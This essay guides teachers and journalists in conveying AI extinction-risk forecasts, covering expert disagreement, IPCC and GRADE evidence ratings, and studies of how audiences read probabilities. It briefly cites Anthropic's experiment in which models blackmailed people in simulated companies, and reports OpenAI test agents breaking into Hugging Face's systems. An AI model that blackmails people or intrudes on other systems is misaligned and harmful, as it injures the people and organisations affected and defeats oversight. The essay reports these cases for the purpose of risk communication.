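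Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of extinction in policy, though not to forecasting in general or to such forecasts as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and that an expert's guess of 10% is not an explanation. They also doubt that numbers communicate the experts' worry well. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to what she calls an otherwise wild claim.

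The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts. In her book *Prophecy*, she argues that forecasts of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". Such widely scattered forecasts must mostly be far from the truth, but that doesn't show they are all equally uninformed. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to being right than the more worried forecasters, so she judges some forecasts better than others. She also believes that attention to these forecasts increases the risk, because frightened people may hand power to those who promise safety.

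Khlaaf objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A prediction that AI will definitely kill everyone by 2036 meets this standard, because it would be proved wrong if anyone were alive in 2037. Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10% chance doesn't meet it, because the forecast also allows for survival.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers usually use vague words instead, which can hide a disagreement even from the experts who use them. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. The point about clarity is right, but accountability is harder to achieve for forecasts of extinction, which matter most, because nobody will be able to score them.

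Safety researchers also argue that if we wait for frequencies, it will be too late. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this may be true of concrete evidence, but answer that governments still have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. The comparison is a little unfair, since companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI, and no similar effort is making an alien invasion more likely. Still, the argument about waiting supports early precautions without supporting any particular probability. Davila Montenegro takes this view, and thinks a credible mechanism of severe harm can justify independent testing and limits on what AI systems may do before anyone has a precise estimate.

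Doubts about risk forecasts also apply to confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain, and suggested that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. A person can accept this principle about who must justify a policy without thinking the risk is low.

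Another reader pointed out that the forecasts have no clear baseline. An astronomer can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit, assuming nobody tries to deflect it. A forecast of AI risk that assumes nobody tries to control AI would make little sense, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of improving them. A low forecast may therefore mean that the forecaster thinks the technology is safe, or that she thinks it is dangerous but expects people to manage the danger.

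Big Technology takes a position between the two camps. It argues that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly fear AI could eliminate humanity and that it would be unwise to discount their fears completely, but that the risk is "completely unquantifiable" and their percentages are guesswork. This distinction is useful to presenters because audiences tend to miss it. A teacher can tell her class that an expert's fear is sincere and worth examining without suggesting that he has measured the risk.

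### Applying Goldman's tests

A presenter who can't judge the evidence may still be able to assess the experts themselves. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five things to examine: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. He is only moderately hopeful about these methods. *No Trespassing!* (2024), a paper in the philosophy journal Erkenntnis, argues that such methods won't reliably take a novice from doubt to a better justified judgement.

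Novices usually can't check an expert's technical premises, so Goldman suggests watching how the experts argue. If one expert can answer every point the other makes, but not vice versa, the first probably knows more. Speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because a skilled debater can have both without it. In Brown's story, neither side has the advantage in answering objections. Soares has an answer about nuclear weapons, and Eric Xing dismisses appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence as "handwaving" and asks for a chain of physical evidence. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups' views also changed little after eight weeks of debate.

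**Agreement.** Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement isn't always extra evidence. Let H be a claim that expert X believes. If expert Y also believes it, Y's opinion adds support only if:

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose X would believe a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. A novice who starts at 50% should move to about 67% on hearing that X believes the claim. If Y is equally reliable and judges the claim independently, Y's agreement should move her to 80%. If Y would agree with X nine times in ten whether or not the claim is true, she should stay at 67%.

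The opinions of a hundred worried employees at one AI company may add little to those of the first few, because they work together and have read many of the same arguments. The same is true of a hundred sceptics who learned their objections from the same critics. Goldman allows that a second person's agreement can also count if that person has heard the first person's reasons, looked hard for flaws and found none. So the opinion of a researcher who once dismissed the danger and changed her mind after studying it is better evidence than that of a researcher whom a company hired because he was already worried.

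Credentials such as degrees and professional posts show a novice that other experts consider someone competent. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder can do research on AI systems, and a superforecaster's record shows skill with short-term questions. No institution certifies anyone's ability to estimate the chance of extinction. Goldman distinguishes people who know the right answers in a field from those who know its evidence and the opinions of its leading researchers. On AI extinction, a presenter can identify only people with the second kind of knowledge. They make good guides to the debate, but their credentials don't show that their forecasts are accurate.

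**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies, a difference that can arise without anyone lying.

Many sceptics think the AI industry's interests explain its warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. He also argues, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Benthall notes that the latest warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments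 help the leading companies recruit certain people. Véliz thinks that for some people the warnings may be a marketing strategy, "at least in part".

Big Technology replies that the warnings are terrible marketing, since they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses that could cost the companies revenue and hurt their share sales. According to Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, MIT Technology Review makes a similar point but accepts that companies have an incentive to portray AI as world-changing. The reply is strong but not conclusive, because warnings meant as marketing can fail, and a warning that hurts share sales might still help with recruitment.

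Two other facts count against marketing as the main explanation. The fear is older than the products, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2003 about a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paper clip factories. The fear is also common outside the leading companies. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which probably underrepresents those companies, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%. But university researchers have interests too, because a field that sounds important attracts money, and Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole discipline is especially hard for a novice to detect.

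People outside the industry can also gain from the position they take. Big Technology mentions the podcast appearances, book deals and lobbying jobs open to whistleblowers. Soares co-wrote a book about the danger, and Véliz wrote one about the limits of prediction. Goldman's test helps only when one side's interests are clearly worse than the other's, which is hard to establish here. A presenter should mention a speaker's interests, as Davila Montenegro recommends, without treating them as proof of insincerity.

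Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best test. An ordinary person can't predict an eclipse, but on the day she can see whether the astronomer was right. For AI, the best record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, because the participants recorded their forecasts in advance. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems scored much higher than they had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

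People can reach opposite verdicts on how accurate past predictions were if no list of predictions was fixed in advance. Ball writes that most of the AI industry's predictions have been wrong. According to Halk TV, Huckins finds that the pessimists' forecasts about AI's capabilities and goals have been uncomfortably accurate in recent years, though she still thinks extinction is unlikely. Ball and Huckins may be remembering different predictions.

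Success on ordinary questions is also a poor guide to skill with very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart by their scores under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. For a forecaster who never goes below 10%, their formula reduces the first figure to roughly ten thousand, still far more questions than most people will ever answer.

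The underestimates of AI progress matter for any risk forecast that depends on the speed of progress, as those of the experts on the institute's 2026 panel did. But the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration also had other reasons for their scepticism, such as the difficulty of killing every human, and high scores on a mathematics test are not evidence against those reasons.

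## Showing how strong the evidence is

Suppose a river has flooded a town in 20 of the past 200 years, and the mayor puts the chance of a flood next year at 10%. A second town has just moved its river into a new channel and has no records for it, so an engineer studies the plans and also says 10%. The forecasts are the same, but a flood next year would change them by very different amounts. If the first town floods, its record becomes 21 floods in 201 years and the forecast rises only to 10.4%. If the engineer thinks her judgement is as informative as about ten years of records, a flood in the second town should raise her forecast from one in ten to two in eleven, or 18%.

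An expert's 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is much more like the engineer's figure than the mayor's. Readers can't tell this from the number, and a range only partly helps. If the engineer said "2% to 30%", readers would know that she is unsure but not why. Someone has to explain separately what the forecast is based on, and climate scientists and medical researchers have written rules for doing so.

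### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to rate the support for a finding before assigning it a probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure.

Authors first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence includes data, theory, models and expert judgement. It is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. Authors then judge the agreement as low, medium or high.

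Author teams use these two ratings to choose their level of confidence in the finding, which can be very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement generally bring higher confidence, but there is no formula, and two teams could choose different levels for the same pair of ratings. Each team must therefore also write a "traceable account" of its reasons. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, teams give the two ratings without a confidence level.

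Likelihood has its own scale, which translates words into probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may base a likelihood on expert elicitation, so surveys of AI researchers would not be ruled out in principle. But they should state how likely an event is only if their confidence is high or very high. They can then leave the confidence level out, and a reader who sees "very likely" on its own can take it that the evidence is good. (The note leaves some room for exceptions, since it implies that authors who give a probability with less confidence should say so.)

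Authors should make weaker claims when they understand less. If they know that a quantity will rise but not by how much, they can state their confidence that it will rise. If they barely understand the process or can't measure it, they should give ratings for evidence and agreement and explain what the outcome depends on. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. AI forecasters could use the same rule. When Geoffrey Irving compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, he could be giving a considered estimate of 50% or saying that he doesn't know.

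Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend rating confidence in a conditional finding separately from confidence in its condition. An author might have high confidence that the collapse of an ice sheet would flood coastal cities, but low confidence about whether the sheet will collapse. Many claims about AI are conditional in this way because they describe what a superintelligence would do if a company built one.

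### GRADE's four levels

Many medical guideline writers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain researchers can be that a treatment's true effect is close to their estimate. The rating can be high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means reviewers are very confident that the estimate is close to the true effect, and "very low" means they think the true effect is probably quite different.

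Reviewers start by rating evidence from randomised trials as high. They usually start at low for observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments. They then look for reasons to change the rating.

| Direction | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they were getting |
| Down | Inconsistency | Similar studies found very different effects |
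| Down | Indirectness | Researchers studied different patients or outcomes from the ones in question |
| Down | Imprecision | Few patients took part, so the estimate has a wide margin of error |
| Down | Publication bias | Researchers probably left disappointing studies unpublished |
| Up | Large effect | The treatment at least halves the risk |
| Up | Dose-response | Larger doses have larger effects |
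| Up | Opposing bias | Known flaws should have hidden the effect, but it appeared anyway |

A serious problem costs one level and a very serious one costs two. Reviewers mostly use the reasons for moving up on observational studies.

An estimated effect can be large even when the evidence for it is uncertain. In June 2020, The Lancet published a graphic about protection against COVID-19. It showed a 16% chance of infection or transmission without eye protection and a 5.5% chance with it, but listed the certainty of the evidence as low. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) later used the graphic in experiments, reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*.

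GRADE can't simply be transferred to AI forecasts, because reviewers start from studies of an effect, and there are no studies of AI-caused extinction. But its concept of indirectness is useful. Anthropic's blackmail experiment is direct evidence about the models it tested in simulated companies, less direct evidence about the same models in real companies, and even less direct evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Explaining this tells an audience more than just calling the evidence weak.

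### How the International AI Safety Report marks uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed and had full discretion over the content. An advisory panel included representatives of 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report is meant to bring together scientific evidence for policymakers and doesn't recommend specific policies, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

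The second International AI Safety Report describes the state of the evidence in ordinary prose rather than with fixed ratings. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* and a longer Computer Weekly article quote or summarise several of these passages on jobs. The authors think it is too soon for a definitive assessment, but they say early evidence suggests that junior positions in fields such as writing and translation are most at risk. They add that people disagree about the future, with some expecting new jobs to offset the losses and others expecting much lower employment and wages.

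They also name specific gaps. Results on standard tests can't by themselves reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, a problem they call an "evaluation gap". They call it "unclear" whether current safeguards will work for more capable systems. Together, they write, such gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim". They say progress could slow or plateau before 2030, or could continue. They attribute the uncertainty about AI's effects to technical breakthroughs, economic conditions and institutions' responses, all of which are hard to predict.

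Describing the strength of evidence in prose suits a young field because a sentence, unlike a label, can explain exactly what is missing. But readers will struggle to compare passages. They can't tell whether the evidence on safeguards, which is "unclear", is stronger or weaker than the evidence on jobs, where it is "too soon" to be definite. The passage on jobs also leaves out how many experts take each side, so readers may picture an even split. Keeping the prose and adding a rating from a short scale to each main finding could make the findings easier to compare.

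### How readers understand words for probability

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, but they don't agree on what the words mean. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the IPCC authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, another could open the IPCC's table of meanings with a click, and two more saw a range of numbers next to each term.

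| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, words alone in the text | Median estimate, words with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, 53% of the estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41% when it included them. Nearly all the errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Access to the table helped only a little, so a glossary at the front of a document is a poor substitute for numbers in the sentence.

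Some of the sentences were confusing double negatives. One described it as very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". The researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, which suggests that the double negatives don't explain the poor results for the low terms.

The problem appears in many countries. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covers 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) counts almost 11,000 valid responses and reports that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, and adding numbers beside the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most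 extreme terms.

Budescu also suggests redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues based new ranges on how Americans use the four words and tested them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most readers would still have the wrong range in mind, so numbers would still be necessary.

Misreadings at the low end matter most for AI, because many forecasts of extinction are very low. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.38%. If a newspaper replaced that number with "very unlikely" and its readers resembled the Illinois volunteers, half of them would take it to mean 33% or more, nearly ninety times the forecast.

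"Unlikely" has another disadvantage, which is that it can direct people's attention to reasons why an event won't happen. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, compared it with positive phrases such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, with 301 British residents, people took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "there is a small probability" to mean about 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. But when asked to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, compared with 43% of those who read "a small probability".

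People also seem to judge how strong the evidence is from the wording of a forecast. In an experiment with invented headlines, 414 people thought a temperature forecast rested on weaker evidence if the scientist called the outcome "unlikely" than if he said there was "a small possibility" of it. The difference was large, at 0.77 standard deviations. For a rainfall forecast, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the effect depends on the topic.

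A presenter can describe an expert's 10% forecast of extinction as "unlikely" or as "a small chance", and either phrase nudges the audience. Using numbers doesn't completely avoid this, since Juanchich and colleagues found that "10–33%" made people think about the event happening, much as "a small probability" did. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. For AI, this would mean reporting a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of no catastrophe.

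### Whether showing uncertainty costs trust

Experts and journalists often leave uncertainty out because they fear that audiences will stop trusting them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

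In the first experiment, people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people. Another added the range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third instead added that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. If we picked at random one person who saw no uncertainty and one who saw the range, the first would trust the number more about 54 times in 100. If the second person had read the statement instead, this would rise to about 65 times in 100. The range didn't measurably change trust in the people behind the number, but the statement reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations.

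The comparison isn't quite fair, because the range also gave people more information than the words did. Someone who reads that unemployment could be "somewhat higher or lower" doesn't know whether the error might be a few thousand people or half a million. So a more precise sentence might do better than the vague one in the experiments.

Readers missed some weaker signals of uncertainty. People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the number no more uncertain than people who read "116,000". A journalist who writes "experts estimate a 10% chance" has therefore probably not warned readers that the figure is uncertain.

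In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range also made no clear difference to how uncertain the unemployment figure seemed. The researchers suggest that people lacked the context to judge whether a range was wide. Readers may therefore need to be told that the range covering the middle half of answers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 1% to 25%, is far wider than the range for an unemployment statistic.

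Readers of a real article on the BBC website saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no significant effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results in a study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. There, a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

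Older studies of environmental health risks had more mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that between 25% and 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. These studies are closer to AI risk than those on unemployment figures because they concerned dangers to people's health. On balance, presenters have little reason to hide a range, but they can't expect everyone to think better of them for showing it.

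### What readers assume when nobody rates the evidence

A range shows uncertainty about a number. Schneider and colleagues studied uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind the number, which is closer to the engineer's problem. They showed American adults versions of The Lancet's graphic with the same figures for eye protection but different labels.

In the first experiment, with 949 people, those who read that the quality or certainty of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less than those who read that it was "high". They also thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it. Whether the label used "quality" or "certainty" made no difference to these answers, though people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

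The second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a version without any label. The table gives the average answers on a seven-point scale.

| Label | Trust in the information | How effective eye protection seemed | Intention to wear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| None | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

People who saw no label trusted the information significantly more than those who saw "low", by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference between no label and "high" was too small to distinguish from chance. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treated unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality, but they also mention that people may start from a neutral assumption and react more strongly to bad news than to good. The averages fit both explanations, since the average for the unlabelled group lies between the other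 two, though closer to "high". This time the groups didn't differ significantly in their intention to wear eye protection.

Leaving off a label for the strength of the evidence isn't neutral when the evidence is weak. Readers will probably trust a headline that gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe more than they would if it included an honest description of the evidence.

Schneider and colleagues point out that health officials who want people to protect themselves may be tempted not to mention that the evidence is poor. Campaigners on AI risk face a similar temptation, as do sceptics who quote a reassuringly low forecast. Teachers and reporters have much less excuse for leaving this out, because their job is to inform.

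### Four claims about AI, rated

The table below applies the IPCC's terms to four claims, starting with the best supported. The ratings are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | Sentence for readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Robust | High | Very high | "In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face." |
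| AI systems can complete much longer software tasks than in 2023 | Medium | High | High | "AI systems can complete much longer software tasks than they could in 2023. There is good evidence for this in software, but less for other kinds of work." |
| By the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Limited | Medium | Low | "The typical AI expert on one forecasting panel sees a 62% chance that AI causes a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. This figure is mostly judgement, and the real chance could be much higher or lower." |
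| AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | Limited | Low | None given | "Experts disagree widely about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave it between a 0.25% and a 12% chance. There is little direct evidence, which does not mean the risk is low." |

OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, and METR has examined the agents' messages. Mastrandrea and colleagues let writers state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, so the statement that the attack happened needs no qualification. A claim about why the agents did it would get a lower rating, because it depends on how investigators interpret the messages.

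**Longer tasks.** METR's time horizons have grown enormously since 2023, but the evidence is rated "medium" rather than "robust" because the horizons come from one organisation's tasks and the latest figure is at the limit of what those tasks can measure. The claim is only that the tasks AI can do have become much longer, which would still be true if the latest figure were far off.

The superforecasters' median probability of a disaster by 2050 was 70%, not far from the experts' 62%. But medians can match while individuals disagree, so the agreement is rated only "medium". With low confidence, an IPCC author shouldn't express the 62% as the likelihood of a disaster, though a presenter can report it as the panel's opinion. A survey is much better evidence of what its respondents think than of what will happen, so the presenter's sentence should make clear which of the two it describes.

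**Extinction.** The support for this claim is mostly argument. The middle half of the experts' forecasts spans a nearly fiftyfold range, and the superforecasters' median was near the bottom of that range. Under the IPCC's rules, the claim gets neither a confidence level nor a likelihood term. The example uses a 2022 tournament because AI Impacts' newer survey didn't ask about extinction alone.

### Ratings are judgements too

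A worried researcher could object to "limited" in the last row, because the IPCC counts theory as evidence and the researcher may think the theoretical case for extinction is strong. A sceptic may reply that there is no evidence, only speculation. Critics of the forecasts could add that the table replaces one set of expert guesses with another.

The IPCC has had this trouble despite its detailed rules. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three of its special reports, mentions criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between the system's scales remain unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that a bare "high confidence" at the end of a sentence seems to add little more than "we think that".

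These are good reasons to publish the explanation along with the rating. If a reviewer writes that she marked an experiment down because its scenarios were unlike real workplaces, a critic can dispute her view of the scenarios, which he couldn't do if she had published only "10%". Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. For AI, an editor could ask people from both camps to do this, and print both ratings if they still differ after discussion.

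Some disagreements about ratings also make no practical difference. If the worried researcher persuaded everyone to raise the evidence rating for extinction from "limited" to "medium", agreement would still be low. High confidence would be hard to justify, so the IPCC's rule would still prevent authors from stating a likelihood.

### When "low confidence" sounds like "unlikely"

In everyday speech, someone who has "low confidence" that a train will arrive on time expects it to be late. A reader could easily take "low confidence that AI will cause extinction" to mean that experts doubt it will. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", but few newspaper readers will have seen that instruction.

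The COVID-19 experiments suggest that the danger is real. The label "low quality" made eye protection seem less effective, even though everyone saw the same figures, 16% and 5.5%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because weak evidence should change people's minds less. A reader who doubted that goggles help before seeing the graphic has reason to keep more of her doubt.

Weak evidence for an AI risk forecast doesn't always justify a lower estimate. A reader who starts at 0.1% and sees a poorly supported forecast of 10% should stay close to 0.1%. A reader who starts at 30% should stay close to 30%, which is higher than if the forecast had been well supported. If both take the weak-evidence label to mean "unlikely", the second has misunderstood it.

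A presenter can reduce the risk by replacing the phrase "low confidence" with a description of the evidence, such as "Nobody has good evidence for a high figure or a low one." In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, vague statements of this sort reduced trust in a number more than ranges did. That loss of trust may be unwelcome for an unemployment statistic, but readers ought to trust a forecast of extinction less. None of these experiments used a forecast of AI risk, so a teacher or editor would do well to try the sentence on a few people first and ask what probability they took from it.

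## Showing how far experts agree, and how audiences react

Readers can't tell from a description of the evidence, or from many common summaries, how far apart the experts' forecasts are. Suppose there are three panels of eight experts, and each expert estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe.

| Panel | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| A | 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 9% |
| B | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 9%, 9%, 9%, 9% |
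| C | 1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 9%, 9%, 9% |

Panels A, B and C each have a median of 5%, a mean of 5% and a range of 1% to 9%. But most experts in A agree, while B is split into two camps and C has a middle group as well. The quartiles, which mark the edges of the middle half of the answers, distinguish A from the other two panels. Both quartiles are 5% in A, but they are 1% and 9% in B and C. A reader needs a chart with a dot for each expert to tell B from C.

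### Six ways to show the spread

| Format | What it reveals | What it hides | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One median | The middle answer | All disagreement | Experts agree on this number |
| Full range | The most extreme answers | How many experts gave them | Opinion is spread evenly across the range |
| Quartiles | Where the middle half lies | The outer half, and any camps | Nearly all experts fall between the quartiles |
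| A dot for each expert | Clusters, gaps and outliers | The experts' reasons, and who influenced whom | The thickest cluster marks the true risk |
| Groups shown separately | Differences between professions | The spread within each group, if only medians appear | The groups hardly overlap |
| Two named opponents | Each side's reasons | Everyone else | Experts are evenly split |

All but the last of these misreadings are plausible guesses. Koehler tested the last one and found that comments from two opposed economists made a panel seem more divided, even to readers who had the exact counts.

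Comparing groups by their medians can exaggerate the gap between them. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but a quarter of the AI experts were more sceptical than the typical superforecaster.

On a printed page, the most informative chart is probably one that shows each answer as a dot, coloured by group, with the quartiles marked. If the article quotes two people, the editor can label their dots so readers see whether their forecasts are typical or extreme. A survey with more than a thousand answers needs columns instead of dots. On the radio, a presenter can give the quartiles in a sentence.

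### Linear and logarithmic axes

Hanania discusses a 2022 chart of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100. The estimates run from 0.1% to 100%, and he describes them as roughly evenly distributed across that range, at least on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% are equally far apart.

If the estimates were spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, a third of the experts would fall between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third between 10% and 100%. On a logarithmic chart ten centimetres wide, each third would take up the same space, and a reader would conclude that experts favour no particular answer. On a linear chart of the same width, the lowest third would take up less than a millimetre, the middle third nine millimetres, and the highest third nine centimetres, so the same reader would see most experts near zero and the rest as scattered alarmists.

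The choice of axis can change whether the experts with low forecasts or those with high forecasts look more divided. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the lower quartile was 1%, the median 10% and the upper quartile 25%. On a linear axis, the gap between the median and the upper quartile (15 points) is wider than the gap between the lower quartile and the median (9 points). On a logarithmic axis, the lower gap is wider, because 10% is ten times 1% but 25% is two and a half times 10%.

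A linear axis suits a public body comparing the benefits of different precautions, since cutting a risk from 20% to 10% prevents a hundred times as much expected harm as cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1%. A logarithmic axis better shows how differently the experts reason, because it separates estimates of one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Neither axis shows how much a disagreement matters for policy. One of Hanania's readers argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would call for very similar responses, though they are well apart on both axes.

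A logarithmic axis also has no zero, so a designer must put experts who answered 0% in a separate column or leave them out. Leaving them out would remove the firmest sceptics from the chart.

### "10% of experts" and "a 10% chance"

Reports of expert opinion often use percentages for both the share of experts who hold a view ("10% of experts") and the probability of an event ("a 10% chance"). AI Impacts' 2024 result combines the two, with 51% of respondents giving a probability of at least 10%.

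A reader can't work out the average forecast from this statement. If those 51% had all answered exactly 10% and everyone else 0%, the mean would be 5.1%. If they had all answered 100% and everyone else just under 10%, it would be almost 56%. In general, if a share *s* of the experts gives a probability of at least *t*, the mean *m* lies within these limits:

*s* × *t* ≤ *m* ≤ *s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*

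AI Impacts reported a mean of 18.3%, so a reader who remembers the result as "a 51% chance" overstates it nearly threefold. The opposite mistake, hearing "a 10% chance" as "10% of experts", makes a common worry seem rare.

Research on election forecasts shows how easily people confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning confused many people and lowered turnout. Messing's online account, also titled *Projecting confidence*, describes an experiment from this research in which participants from a national sample saw a forecast for a hypothetical race. It reports a large gap in certainty between those who saw a probability and those who saw the equivalent share of the vote.

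One likely reason is that a small lead in votes can mean a large probability of winning. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a candidate she expects to get 52% of the vote has an 84% chance of winning, and one she expects to get 54% has a 98% chance. Someone who mistakes 84% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide. Before the 2016 American election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and many people took this to mean that she was certain to win, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*.

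These experiments didn't test statements about AI, where the share of experts and the probability they give describe different things, so the confusion could be stronger or weaker there. A simple precaution is to use the percent sign only for the probability and describe the share of experts in words, as in "about half of the researchers who replied put the chance at 10% or more".

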